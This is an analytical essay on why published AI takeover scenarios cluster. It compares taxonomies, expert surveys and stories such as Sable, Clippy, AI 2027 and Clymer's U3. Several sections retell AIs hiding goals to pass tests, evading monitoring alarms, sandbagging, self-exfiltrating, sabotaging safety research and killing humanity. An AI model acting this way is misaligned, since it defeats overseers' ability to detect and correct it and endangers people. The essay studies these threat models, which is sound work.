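# Why the same AI takeover stories keep getting written: plot, genre, advocacy and plausibility

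## What is an AI takeover story, and why ask which ones get written?

An AI takeover story describes how artificial intelligence could gain the power over the future that people hold now. Novelists and film-makers have told such stories for about a century. More recently, researchers, forecasters and campaigners have written them too, often in earnest. Many of the stories share a plot in which one capable, secretive AI pursues its own goal, and the ending is either human extinction or something near paradise. The possibilities are much more varied, as two sketches may show.

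A company trains an AI system to do research. The system becomes better at planning than its makers and, during training, picks up an aim that nobody gave it. It works out that the company would retrain it if anyone discovered this aim, so it behaves well, passes its tests and waits. Then it copies itself to computers outside the company and gathers money and helpers. By the time anyone understands what has happened, nobody can switch it off.

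Suppose instead that firms hand purchasing, hiring and investment decisions to AI systems because rivals that have done so are doing better. Wages and household spending shrink as a share of the economy, and producers pay less attention to what people want. Governments shift from taxing workers to taxing AI profits, which gives them less reason to listen to voters. Output still grows every year. Eventually, AI-run businesses outbid households for land and energy, and people can no longer change course, even though no AI system plotted against them.

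The slipping economy comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output and that payments for labor have taken around 60% of it for over a century. They argue that the economy serves people tolerably well because it depends on them as workers and customers, and that it may stop serving them well if that dependence ends.

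### The vocabulary

From here on, *AI takeover* means an outcome in which AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future, however they came to make them. Kulveit and colleagues use "takeover" more narrowly, contrasting the gradual process they describe with "abrupt takeover". The wider definition leaves open whether a takeover needs a culprit. But it is hard to apply if every AI in the economy does exactly what its owner asks, because it is then unclear whose unendorsed goals are in charge. Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of alignment to whole societies as well as to machines. They argue that an economy or a state can drift away from what people want, and that making each AI obey its designers would not be enough to stop it.

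A *takeover scenario* is a step-by-step account of how a takeover could happen, whatever the author's purpose in writing it. In a *structural scenario*, people lose control through competition and delegation, with no single AI plotting to take it.

An AI system is *agentic* if it makes and carries out its own plans to pursue goals over an extended period, as a program that runs a shop for a month does. A system is *misaligned* if its goals or behavior depart from what its developers or users intended. *Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The transition might take days or decades. A *unipolar* world has one dominant AI system or project, while a *multipolar* world has many of comparable power.

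A *scenario space* is the set of all possible combinations of these features. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a small one for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its two variables are the speed of progress and whether development is concentrated in few or many hands. CFG placed five scenarios in this space and gave each two endings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a longer list of features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or several cause it, and whether events unfold linearly. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintended, multi-agent and non-linear. Each added feature multiplies the number of combinations, so nobody could write a story for every one. A *sparse region* is a part of the space with few or no detailed stories.

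### What the different kinds of text are for

A *scenario forecast* is a dated narrative that its authors offer as a serious guess about the future. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from over 100 people. The scenario is detailed partly so that readers can check later what it got wrong. Kokotajlo had already tried this kind of forecast in August 2021, when he foresaw sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

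A *vignette* is a short sketch of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. The research group AI Impacts began collecting them with its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). It wanted to check that abstract views about AI, including hypothesized extinctions and proposed safe outcomes, have some coherent concrete version. It also hoped to cover more of the possible scenarios "to decrease bias in thinking about the future". So people have suspected since at least 2021 that writers were missing some of these scenarios.

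Some books pair an argument with an *illustrative story*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devote one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about a fictional AI named Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and warn against fixating on one narrative. The arguments in Part I are supposed to make the case, and Sable's story to make the danger feel real. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply to the book, objects that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that the book offers vague theory instead of evidence. Since Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on Part I, the objection has to be answered there rather than by improving Sable's story.

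A *novel or film* has to hold an audience, but its plot need not be probable. Yudkowsky made this point in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, long before he wrote about Sable. A forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one at every turn, down to the color of a character's earrings, and cannot write "I don't know". He was writing about science fiction, but the same constraint applies to anyone who writes a narrative. *AI 2027* avoids it only in part, by having two endings.

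*Policy planning scenarios* help people choose what to do. CFG's five futures differ widely so that planners can test a policy against several of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, also lays out several trajectories, but argues that every one except an internationally agreed halt carries an unacceptable risk. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and recommends a single course in detail, an agreement between the US and China that delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group holds that most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, and it wanted to test its own proposal this way.

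In practice, the kinds overlap. *AI 2040* presents its agreement as a recommendation and the agreement's effects as predictions. One objection that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that it conflates the realistic with the aspirational. Readers may also confuse the two when a text is clear about its status. In Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (2026), a columnist who had published a book of hypothetical scenarios complained that people still asked for advice based on it, despite an explicit warning not to.

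These are landmarks of the past dozen years:

- 2014: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an argued book that many readers remember for a single AI racing ahead of everyone.
- 2019: Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, an essay with two slow takeovers by many systems.
- March 2021: Andrew Critch's "Production Web", a structural scenario in which automated companies use up what humans need to live.
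- August 2021: Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast and the forerunner of *AI 2027*.
- October 2021: the AI Vignettes Project, a collection of short future histories.
- January 2025: *Gradual Disempowerment*, an academic case for takeover without a plotter.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.
- July 2025: *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, five planning scenarios for European policymakers.
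- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an argued book with the Sable story inside it.
- July 2026: *AI 2040*, a recommended future in scenario form.

### Two explanations for the resemblance

The *selection explanation* holds that stories cluster because some combinations are easier to tell, sell, use or think of. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives an early version, called "good-story bias". Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such an end might be far more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from what they watch and read, they will overrate dramatic futures and should shift some belief toward boring ones. Bostrom offered this as a supposition, without measurements to support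 it. The argument is also about audiences, so it explains what serious forecasters write only if they are influenced by such stories themselves or want to attract an audience.

A writer's method could also affect which stories get written. According to the Gizmodo columnist, speculative writers start from an apocalypse and work backwards. The AI Futures Project says its team wrote *AI 2027* forwards, without aiming for a particular ending, and arrived at the race ending. They added the slowdown ending because they wanted to show a more hopeful one. This is their own account, but it is specific, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Writing forwards doesn't entirely remove selection, because at each step the writer still follows whichever continuation comes to mind.

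The *plausibility explanation* holds that stories cluster because the missing combinations are unlikely or incoherent. For example, stories in which people stay in charge despite a vastly superior AI that wants something else may be missing from the literature because nobody can make them plausible. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if almost all paths lead to the same endpoint, we can predict the endpoint without knowing the path. They invite skeptics to write an equally detailed story that ends well, and report that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

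That argument, if it is sound, explains why the stories have similar endings. It does not explain why they take similar routes, and it even counts against expecting them to, because it depends on many routes being open. The same page sketches three other ways the story could have begun, including a slow spread of AI through the economy with no breakthrough. It presents these as live possibilities but does not develop them at length, citing a lack of time and space for ten stories.

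So both explanations can be true of a single book. Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose their setup because "it's plausible and easy to write." They set the story close to the present because a later start would have meant inventing more technology. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the short answer to why there is only one AI as smart as Sable is "In part because it's realistic," which leaves room for other reasons.

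Suppose the number of stories about a scenario is proportional to its probability multiplied by how easy it is to write. A scenario that is twice as likely as another and five times as easy to write will then get ten times as many stories. People who defend the popular scenario as more likely and people who say that storytelling has inflated its share would both be right, but a reader who takes the ten-to-one ratio for the odds would overestimate its relative likelihood by a factor of five.

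The separation is harder than the arithmetic suggests because "plausible" has two meanings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of messy, contingent details that would seem unbelievable in a story, and they call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Plausibility in that sense is how believable a story is to its readers and, like ease of writing, it affects which stories get written. An author who reports choosing a plot because it was plausible might mean that readers would believe it or that it was likely to happen.

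A dull scenario isn't necessarily the true one, either. On Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who also rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, described several futures in which people turn the economy over to millions of AIs, possibly without any moment when the machines "go rogue". He argued that we should ask how plausible these futures are, rather than whether they are more or less like science fiction than the fast takeovers. He also observed that history need not take the least sci-fi path. Bostrom's correction is a reason to look harder at neglected possibilities, but it is no guide to how likely any of them is.

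### What depends on the answer

People prepare for dangers they can picture. Kulveit and colleagues write that the prospect of abrupt action by misaligned systems, along with deliberate misuse, has motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. That work includes methods for keeping AI honest and tests for dangerous abilities. These measures suit the story of an AI that hides its aims, but they would do little if people gradually lost control of the economy, since every system involved might pass its test. To address that danger, Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how much influence people have lost and to protect what remains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts much of the work after deployment, in managing how AI enters society and seeing that people's needs are met.

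Politicians read these texts too. Vice President JD Vance has said he read *AI 2027*, and Gizmodo reports that members of the European Parliament read *Europe 2031*, a 2026 story about a continent shut out of the AI race. Reading a story doesn't mean acting on it, but officials have limited attention, and a scenario with characters and dates is more likely to get it than one that exists only as a cell in a table.

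If selection explains most of the clustering, governments and laboratories may be neglecting likely dangers because those dangers make poor reading. If plausibility explains most of it, a campaign to write scenarios for every sparse region would waste scarce effort on things that will not happen. Some scenario writers still want more scenarios. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen (2026) asks for a large set of competing concrete scenarios, both predictions and plans.

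A neglected scenario can also gain attention later. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, in contrast to the conventional sudden takeovers that go back to Yudkowsky in 2008, and already criticizes two of the gradual accounts. Christiano's essay shows that the idea is older than the label. Still, the sudden takeover had a head start of about a decade, and whether that time was wasted depends on how likely the gradual scenario was all along.

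## Do published takeover scenarios really cluster?

By 2021, several people had published stories of AI takeover, and it was hard to tell how they differed. The researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent ones. They found that the stories differed mainly in whether takeoff is sudden, whether one AI or many take over, and where the AI's unwanted goals come from.

In *outer misalignment*, developers train an AI toward the wrong target and it learns that target. For example, they might reward it for lowering reported crime when they want less crime. In *inner misalignment*, the AI learns some goal other than the one developers rewarded, such as not being shut down.

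These are the seven scenarios:

- *Brain in a box*: One AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes control, as in the best-remembered part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- *Flash economy* (Critch): Several AIs become superintelligent within months, divide up the world's industries, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.
- *What failure looks like, part 1* (Christiano): AIs throughout society pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people's own goals gradually lose influence.
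- *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano): People patch each failure as it appears, until the AIs find it easier to seize the sensors by which people judge them than to do good work.
- *Production Web* (Critch): Much the same as the flash economy, but over years, with automated companies that maximize output.
- *What failure looks like, part 2* (Christiano): AIs that learned to seek influence behave well until a crisis, when a cascade of failures leaves them in charge.
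- *Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo): Many AIs compete without any sudden jump, until one pulls far enough ahead to defeat everyone else.

The seven scenarios are more varied than the stereotype of a single scheming machine. Only two end with one AI in control, and five have no sudden jump. But Clarke and Martin also pointed out that all seven involve highly agentic, generally capable AIs. The seven include part 1 of *What failure looks like*, in which no AI ever openly seizes power.

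### Counting the combinations

Suppose we describe each scenario by five yes-or-no features: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether a single AI takes over, whether the misalignment is outer, whether the AI is agentic and whether it is general. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. If every story has an agentic and general AI, only the other three features vary, so the stories can fill at most 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, however many stories people write.

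The seven scenarios cover most of the eight combinations. Christiano's part 1, his alignment failure story and Production Web share one (gradual, many AIs, outer misalignment). Each of the other four scenarios has a different one, which makes five. Clarke and Martin also describe a brain in a box with inner misalignment and allow either kind of misalignment in Kokotajlo's scenario, which brings the total to seven. The missing combination is a sudden jump that produces several AIs, each with a goal it picked up in training.

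The seven stories fill five of the 32 possible combinations, which is close to the six or so expected if they were scattered at random. It is more striking that all seven are agentic and general, which puts them in the same quarter of the space. If coin tosses decided whether each story was agentic and whether it was general, this would happen about once in 16,000 tries.

Clarke and Martin had a reason to expect agentic AIs. A non-agentic system is by definition worse than people at planning for the future, so they found it hard to imagine one taking control of the future. That would account for 16 of the 24 empty combinations. They had no such objection to the other eight, in which the AI is agentic but narrow, meaning capable in only one area. They said that hardly anyone seemed to have discussed such takeovers and that they would welcome more scenarios about them, so by their own account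 a third of the empty combinations were unexplored rather than implausible.

The count of 32 treats all combinations as equally likely and all features as independent, which they are not. It also reduces matters of degree to two categories. Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a continuum, and the three scenarios that share a combination are at different points on it. In Christiano's part 1, the AIs' targets are close enough to what people want that Clarke and Martin give perhaps even odds that some humans are left alone. In his alignment failure story, the targets are easier to fake, and the AIs kill or completely disempower everyone. In Production Web, the AIs aren't even trying to please people.

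The share of empty combinations also means little by itself, because it depends on how many features we list. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so a hundred stories would leave at least 90% of them empty.

In a sequel, Martin, with Clarke's help, added four more features: which crucial decisions people get wrong, how strongly competition pushes them to deploy AI, how capable an AI must be to take over, and how far short-term fixes can correct its behavior. Varying these produced four new scenarios:

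- A narrow AI takes over with "a single good trick", such as exceptional skill at manipulation or cyberattack.
- Accidents with AI do so much damage that society is already falling apart when the takeover comes.
- Military AIs that faithfully serve their operators misjudge one another's strength and fight ruinous wars.
- The automated companies of Production Web cheat and then attack each other, killing people as a side effect.

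The first of these combines features in a way that Clarke and Martin had found in no scenario. The wars between AIs are also new, since none of the original seven has a plot that depends on one. The four sketches show that a writer with a list of features can easily find plots that the existing literature has missed. Each is only a paragraph or two long, so they do not show that anyone could work out these plots in detail.

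### Four later texts

Clarke and Martin's comparison is now five years old, so the table below applies their questions to four texts from 2025. A question mark indicates a doubtful coding. Three of the texts, *AI 2027*, the Sable story and *Gradual Disempowerment*, are familiar by now. The fourth, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, is a short story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. It follows U3, an AI that comes out of training with hidden ambitions, takes over its developer's data centers and attacks humanity with engineered diseases.

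| Text | Sudden jump? | How many AIs take over? | Misalignment | Agentic? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes (?) | One, formed from two (?) | Inner | Yes | Extinction |
| Sable story | Yes (?) | One | Inner | Yes | Extinction |
| Clymer | Yes | One, with rivals (?) | Inner | Yes | About 3% survive, under AI rule |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | Many | Neither fits (?) | Not necessarily (?) | Permanent loss of influence |

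The first three rows closely resemble one another and the brain in a box scenario with inner misalignment. So the well-known narratives of 2025 are less varied than the seven scenarios of 2021. They also return to the oldest part of the literature. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observed that some earlier writing focused on especially dramatic take-offs, in which AI progress feeds on itself or one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He added that, perhaps as a result, some people assumed misaligned AI could be an existential risk only in such conditions.

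The uncertain codings matter most when we count the AIs involved. In *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems strike a bargain and build a joint successor, Consensus-1. If we count the two systems as taking over together, the story has the one combination that none of the 2021 scenarios covered. If we count only Consensus-1, the story is another single-AI takeover.

In Clymer's story, other AIs have different goals, and some are loyal to their makers. They warn that the tests U3 has passed do not work, and one of them, Claudius, accuses U3 outright. Officials ignore the warnings because companies that have fallen behind have an incentive to call the leader reckless. U3 replaces some of its rivals with imitations and leaves the best-defended data centers alone. The story has many AIs and one of them wins, and a single yes-or-no feature can't record both facts.

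Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects to the same feature of *AI 2027* in *My response to AI 2027*. He argues that the biological attack in the race ending is far from certain to succeed, because a world with such powerful technology would also have much better defenses. He asks what would happen if both sides had AI superpowers instead of just one. The number of AIs in a story matters less to him than how many are strong enough to affect the outcome.

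*Gradual Disempowerment* is the only one of the four that is far from the others. It has many AIs and no jump, like Christiano's part 1, but it fits the table badly. The misalignment question is about AIs whose goals differ from what their developers wanted, and the danger in this paper doesn't require such a difference. It is also unclear whether to code the paper as agentic, since its argument doesn't depend on an AI with long-range plans of its own. If we code it as non-agentic, it falls in the half of the space that Clarke and Martin thought implausible for a takeover.

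The ending of Clymer's story fills a smaller gap because it falls between extinction and paradise, though it is hardly moderate. U3 keeps "a grain of morality" and houses the survivors under glass domes, where some learn to be happy again. None of the four texts features a narrow AI.

Coding a story records what is in it, which may differ from what its author expects to happen. Clymer writes that his story is "not a prediction" and that he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. He describes it as a sample from the most devastating futures he still finds plausible. He also thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, both of the AI Futures Project, for conversations that inspired it, so his story and *AI 2027* are not independent evidence of what writers come up with.

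### What researchers thought likely in 2020

If the stories cluster because experts agree on what is likely, a survey of experts should show that agreement. Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran one in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it.

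Three of the scenarios were takeovers: the brain in a box, which the survey called "Superintelligence", and the two parts of *What failure looks like*. The other two named scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a human war made worse by AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". As a group, the researchers had no favorite among the named scenarios, although the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the rest. Many individual researchers did have a favorite, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

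Carlier and his colleagues also reported that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. This is weak evidence of strong disagreement, because six options that add up to 100% average less than 17% each, and only people who spread their probability quite evenly could avoid giving one a low number. Stronger evidence is that 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. But respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6.

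The 20% for "other" suggests that much of what worried researchers had not been written down, and most of the scenarios they described in their comments had no public write-up. But at least a few were variations on the named takeovers, so not all of the 20% was new. Some respondents may also have been thinking of humanity falling permanently short of its potential because it used AI badly, which the definition of catastrophe included.

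Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt it, or to think that something else would happen first.

The survey predates ChatGPT and all four texts in the table, and newer surveys of AI experts don't necessarily ask the same question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their general beliefs but did not ask them to divide the risk among scenarios. It also noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

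In Field's sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. So a large minority of these experts reject a premise shared by all the 2021 scenarios and nearly every other takeover story. They wouldn't necessarily prefer stories about another kind of takeover, since those who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

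### Other collections, other features

Reviewers who start from different texts find different clusters. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's AGI safety team, sorts well-known arguments about misaligned AI by technical cause and by path to catastrophe, and puts five of them in a single category. In all five, flawed feedback and badly generalized goals together produce a misaligned AI that seeks power. The reviewers took this overlap as a sign that researchers agree more than their disputes suggest, an explanation that attributes the clustering to plausibility. But they chose the most popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, which left out many of the texts most likely to differ.

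The DeepMind team also placed part 2 of *What failure looks like* in that category, although Clarke and Martin treat it as a story about many AIs. Neither classification is mistaken, because the DeepMind team expected any realistic future to contain many AIs and used a separate category only for disasters caused by complicated interactions between systems. They found gaps in this separate category. For example, Production Web shows how such interactions might go wrong with outer misalignment, but they found no scenario in which inner misalignment, where goals generalize badly, leads to that kind of disaster.

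The broadest count is in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. It reviews 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and finds 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, though only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. In the other eight, people can eventually contain the harm. Those eight involve two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

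On these numbers, extinction is the most common outcome but accounts for only a third of the concrete scenarios. However, losing control of an AI is not the same as a takeover. In one of the eight, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline, but the AI never makes the most consequential decisions about the future. If we drop all eight for that reason, every remaining scenario ends in extinction.

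Stix and colleagues' choice of scenarios also affects the result. They excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain for their method, and they excluded good outcomes altogether. They acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. Yet they also suggest that there are so few extinction scenarios because such stories are hard to tell clearly when so much is unknown, and because there may not be many ways for AI to kill everyone. The first reason is about selection and the second about plausibility, but both explain a shortage of extinction stories rather than an excess.

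Their review also found that all 12 concrete scenarios are very destructive, with estimated damage starting at about $30 billion, and that most of the literature assumes events take place in the United States. Clarke and Martin's features would not capture either pattern.

Sometimes scenarios cluster because of the topic chosen for the collection. All or almost all humans die in every scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because that is the paper's subject. The scenarios differ in who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. One scheme reviewed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies global catastrophes by how advanced the AI is and whose agency is involved. It has categories for narrow AI and for disasters with no agent behind them,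 so a collection based on it would include cases that a list of takeovers leaves out.

Endings seem to cluster more than the routes to them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) examined statements by experts who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. These experts most often predicted extinction, though some expected civilization to collapse or humanity to be permanently subjugated. The routes ranged from a sudden takeover by one AI that had pretended to cooperate to a gradual transfer of political, economic and social functions. The paper's authors all work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, or the AI company Conjecture, so they have an interest in treating these views as a single school. But their description of the routes fits what Clarke and Martin found.

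Published takeover scenarios do cluster, but more on some features than others. They are most alike in the kind of AI, which is almost always agentic and general, and in the scale of the disaster. They vary much more in speed, the number of AIs and the source of the AIs' goals, at least in the research essays. The stereotype of one secretive AI that kills everyone fits the best-known recent narratives fairly well but the wider research literature rather poorly. Since the narratives reach far more readers, the public probably sees a narrower range of scenarios than researchers have written about.

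## How do thriller, heist and escape plots shape the takeover?

The AI in a takeover story is nearly always agentic and general, possibly because three familiar film plots need such a character. In an escape, somebody gets out of confinement; in a heist, somebody plans and carries out a theft; and in a thriller, a secret nearly comes out while time runs short. Each plot is a sequence of beats, the screenwriter's word for the events that move a story along, and each beat assumes something about the AI and the world around it.

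| Plot | Beat | What the AI must be like | What the world must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Confinement | It wants something its makers won't allow | The barrier makes a real difference |
| Escape | Opportunity | It can spot a gap and use it | Nobody is watching at the right moment |
| Escape | Freedom | It can run without its makers | They can't get it back, so one event changes everything |
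| Heist | Plan | It has a lasting aim and thinks far ahead | Taking power serves that aim better than obeying |
| Heist | Helpers | It can persuade, pay or deceive people | Some people don't ask whom they are working for |
| Heist | Acquisition | It can earn or steal | Money and computers change hands without close checks |
| Heist | Strike | It can win at one blow | No rival or defender is strong enough to stop it |
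| Thriller | Secret | It hides its intentions | Overseers can't see past its behavior |
| Thriller | Near-discovery | It leaves clues | A few people notice and can't convince the rest |
| Thriller | Race against time | It grows stronger while people argue | Defenders learn the truth too late |

Most of these beats require a general AI with goals. A story about an economy that slowly stops serving people, for example, has no secret plan and no escape. So a writer who starts with one of these plots will end up with an agentic, general AI without asking whether that kind of AI is the most likely to take over. The plots also suit a single AI best, although a group of AIs with the same goal would also work. But someone who reasoned carefully about a dangerous AI, with no film in mind, might come up with some of the same beats.

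### Three stories, beat by beat

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) fits all three plots into about a month. A researcher at a fictional technology company starts a routine experiment and goes out to bars. At three in the morning, when nobody is watching the logs, the AI suddenly realizes that it is an agent in a world. It has read an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, notices how well the description fits, and begins to act the part. Its training tasks need internet access, which it uses to copy itself to an outside computer while the researcher sleeps.

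In a heist that takes a weekend, Clippy steals a fortune in cryptocurrency, rents all the computing power it can find and spreads to about a billion devices. On Monday, a much larger AI at a national laboratory works out what is happening and tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers don't have the authority to do that, so they rerun the analysis in case it is a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the other AI before they finish. By the time people start shutting down parts of the internet on Thursday, a far more capable Clippy is about to come online.

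The Sable story has most of the same plot beats at a slower pace. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells it chapter by chapter. The fictional company Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard math problems for 16 hours overnight. Sable spends much of that time improving how it thinks, until its dangerous thoughts no longer trigger Galvanic's alarms. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because that would earn it "more attention than it wants", a line from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

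Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the night's work and release Sable to corporate customers. Sable's copies coordinate, steal the file that contains Sable and set up an instance that nobody monitors. Over the following months, Sable takes jobs as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, supplies criminals with tools and sabotages rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic that weakens humanity but lets Sable choose whom to save.

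Sable comes closest to being discovered when police arrest a researcher who says that his AI suggested the project, but in the logs, the AI repeatedly warns him against it. The defenders then come to depend on their enemy, giving every available AI chip to a smaller version of Sable because it can design cures. Robots replace the workers who die. Sable becomes a superintelligence only three years after leaving the laboratory, and then it kills the remaining humans.

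In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the central AI, Agent-4, does not escape. It stays in its datacenter, where people trust it with more and more, and plans to build a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. In a footnote, AI Futures Project notes that earlier discussions of takeover often had the AI break out, but judges that the risk of someone noticing an escape would probably outweigh the benefits.

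From then on, the plot is mostly a thriller. An older AI finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, the safety team writes a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Time pressure hurts the defenders in an unusual way, because a Chinese company is two months behind and the committee sees any time spent checking Agent-4 as time lost to China.

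In 2026, one blogger read *AI 2027* as science fiction and found two much older plots in it: hubris, in which people reach too high and fall, and the treacherous adviser, who runs the kingdom while the king still believes he does. Calling it science fiction was partly a compliment, because the blogger thought the hardest science fiction takes a premise literally and works out what follows. The adviser plot fits the later part of the story better than a heist does, because Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, has little need to steal. Officials keep giving it authority because its advice is excellent, and it betrays them when people are richer and healthier than ever.

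### Does the resemblance to films count against the stories?

In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that takeover stories simplify events as films do, with a single turning point, a lone genius and a small cast, and that history rarely works that way. He doesn't object to their sounding like science fiction, since self-driving cars once did too. His opening example is the film *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing breaks the German codes with a team of about six after an idea comes to him in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and cryptographers of the time already knew the idea.

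Lee was mainly criticizing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the turning point comes when an AI starts to improve itself. Lee replied that AI was already helping to build its successors without any such turning point. He counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 where the company had used earlier or specialized versions of Llama to select or produce training data. Meanwhile, the number of people credited had grown from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He expected AI to take over more of the work gradually. Even if AI eventually did all the work, he argued, productivity wouldn't necessarily jump, because AI would already have been doing most of it.

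That last step is weaker than it looks. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of building its successor almost instantly, while people do the other 10% at their usual pace. The project takes a tenth as long as it would with people alone. If the human share then falls to 1%, it takes a hundredth as long. Most of the acceleration can therefore come at the end, when AI is already doing nearly everything, as a reader suggested in a comment on Lee's article. But a shortage of computing power can also limit progress. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, yet research advances only about 50 times faster because there aren't enough computers to run all the experiments.

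Clippy's awakening is the kind of moment Lee had in mind. *AI 2027* is more gradual. In the version Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI makes the leading company's research 50% faster in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and ten times as fast that June. The plot still has a turning point, but it is the committee's vote rather than an event inside the AI.

Sable is harder to classify. A commenter on *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, pointed out that Sable considers improving itself early on and decides against it, because it doesn't yet know how to keep its goals intact. The plot therefore doesn't need runaway self-improvement until humanity has nearly lost. Clara Collier, a critic of the book, withdrew her claim that it did, but maintained in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the scenario makes sense only if the first human-level AI is radically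 different from the systems before it. Both points can be true, since an AI could be far ahead of its predecessors without improving itself any further.

Lee's second complaint was about the lone genius. He argued that companies will run many copies of an AI for many customers, because the world has more computing power than one copy could use efficiently. A person who would lose to a chess computer has a chance if they have a chess computer of their own. Likewise, somebody who learns that a chatbot is trying to take over the world could ask another chatbot for help.

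This defense works only if the second chatbot is on the customer's side. Sable's victims do what Lee recommends when they ask the smaller version of Sable for cures, and Sable spreads through the copies that customers run. In *AI 2027*, the narrator uses the single name "Agent-4" for hundreds of thousands of copies. AI Futures Project defends this by saying that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organization and far less divided into factions. If that is right, the number of copies matters less than the number of independently built AIs.

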